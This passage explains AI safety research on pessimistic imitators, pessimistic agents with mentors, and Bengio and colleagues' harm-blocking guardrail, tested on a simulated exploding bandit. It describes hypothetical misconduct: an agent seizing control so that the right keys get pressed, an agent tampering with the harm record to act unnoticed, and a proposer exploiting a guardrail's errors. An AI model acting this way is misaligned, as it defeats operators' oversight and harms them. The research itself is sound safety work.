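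If the shortest program for the caretaker's policy has 1,000 bits, its prior weight in Solomonoff's mixture is $2^{-1000}$, and the guarantee needs a still smaller $\alpha$. Switching programs that are 100 bits longer than the leading hypothesis would then be plausible at first, and each simple new event could prompt a request for help. The imitator would be safe but might interrupt the caretaker constantly, at least until her answers had ruled out most of these programs.

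The other obstacle is computation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that the imitator becomes computable if the hypotheses are limited to programs that run in linear time. But Cohen and colleagues call a practical version an open problem, and wrote in 2024 that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained on this principle. They suggest an ensemble as a possible first step, but would not endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that its members covered every important hypothesis.

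An ensemble of ordinary language models could fail even if every member were an excellent predictor, because each member approximates the whole mixture rather than one hypothesis within it. Suppose five such models all assign a probability of 0.001 to leaving the heater on after a power cut, and predict that this behaviour will continue once it has happened. The minimum of the five probabilities is still 0.001, the models agree and so don't trigger a request for help, and the always-on policy still diverges by about 6.9 nats. To help, the ensemble would need at least one member that behaves like a caretaker who would never leave the heater on.

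Simpler ways of asking for help have worked in practice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite experiments by Zhang and Cho in 2017, whose driving program asked for help when it predicted that its error would be large. They also cite Menda and colleagues, who found in 2019 that their imitator became more robust by deferring when the models in an ensemble disagreed. All of these experiments took place in environments that restart after a failure, where a missed request does no lasting harm.

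In his Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) identified a need for more efficient, high-quality estimates of uncertainty. He developed a form of Gaussian process whose computing time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, rather than with its cube. It did well on standard regression tests, but those are very different from predicting what a person would do.

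Asking for help also depends on someone being able to answer. The caretaker may be unreachable during a power cut, or may not know what to do. If she does answer, the agent learns what she would do, which is what the theorem requires, but her choice may still be unwise.

### Tasks that no demonstrator could do

Readers discussing the proposal online disagreed about whether it could work for the tasks people most want advanced AI to do. One objected that it fails when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, which would require a more direct account of good and bad outcomes. Another replied that where past rewards reliably predict future rewards, past behaviour is probably a reliable guide to normal behaviour too, but added that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. The first reader answered that rewards generalise further than behaviour, because a person can reasonably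 reward a program for winning a chess game or curing malaria even if they would never have taken the same steps.

Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say that any KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also restrict superhuman ability, and that they offer only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

The effect of the limit depends on how unusual the individual steps are. Suppose a competent player would choose each move of a brilliant 40-move chess game half the time. Playing that exact game with certainty diverges from the competent player by about 28 nats. If the player would choose each move only one time in ten, the divergence is 92 nats. The game can be far better than the player would ever manage, even though the player might make any one of its moves. Similarly, a cure for malaria could consist of individually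 ordinary laboratory steps. If it required steps that no scientist would ever take, the limit would rule it out.

A pessimistic base policy could make a larger budget acceptable. A budget of 92 nats around an ordinary imitator would be more than enough for the 69-nat switch in the theorem on new situations. Around a pessimistic imitator that includes the careful caretaker among its hypotheses, the same budget would allow the brilliant game but not leaving the heater on for a hundred nights, which would take 2,072 nats. This works only if the acts the designers fear are ones that the demonstrators practically never perform. No limit on the distance from the demonstrators can distinguish a harmful plan made of ordinary steps from a cure.

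### Pessimism about consequences

The pessimistic imitator grew out of earlier work on agents that are cautious about the world instead of about a demonstrator. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps just enough of its most probable world models to make up a set share of the posterior weight, such as 95%. It values each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and chooses the plan with the highest value.

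Worst-case planning discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. The designers can also make the agent pessimistic enough that, for any event up to a chosen level of complexity, it will very probably never be the first to cause that event. They need to know how complex the event might be, but not how to define it.

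An agent may need to be very pessimistic. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a strange switching pattern would start a fire, one that considers only 95% of the posterior weight may ignore that possibility. It has to consider more than 99.9% to be sure of including it.

In a forum post with the same title, Cohen illustrates what pessimism adds with an advanced agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. If the agent gives enough weight to the second hypothesis, it might seize control to make sure the right keys are pressed. A pessimistic agent that also considers the first hypothesis would expect a low reward from doing so. Cohen acknowledges that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become particularly superhuman. He suggests approximating the method with an adversary that searches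 for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look foolish.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to a guardrail, a separate system that checks each proposed act and blocks it if it seems too dangerous. Like the pessimistic imitator, the guardrail keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, but these are theories about the world. It uses the *highest* probability of harm that any theory in the set gives. If $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the true theory in the set, this is at least the true probability of harm. Unlike the imitator, which needs demonstrators who avoid the harm, the guardrail needs data that show what counts as harm.

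Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The average reward from each arm depended on a hidden list of ten binary values, one of 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeded a certain threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the agent's goal of getting high rewards conflicted with its safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

The guardrail blocked few acts when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a simple guardrail based on the average probability of harm, sometimes slightly better or worse. Safety also depended on the threshold for blocking. Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list let many explosions happen when it allowed pulls with a 10% risk, because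 taking that risk 25 times leads to an explosion 93% of the time.

Pessimism therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this test, but the conditions favoured averaging. The simulation drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the guardrail started with, so the average was calibrated, and the agent did not look for acts whose danger the guardrail underestimated.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss a case with the same structure as the power cut, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so ordinary data cannot distinguish them, and an agent could do damage unnoticed by tampering with the record. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories stay in the plausible set. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

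In practice, a neural network would probably have to estimate these probabilities, and its estimates would contain errors. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop the agent that proposes the acts from learning to exploit those errors.
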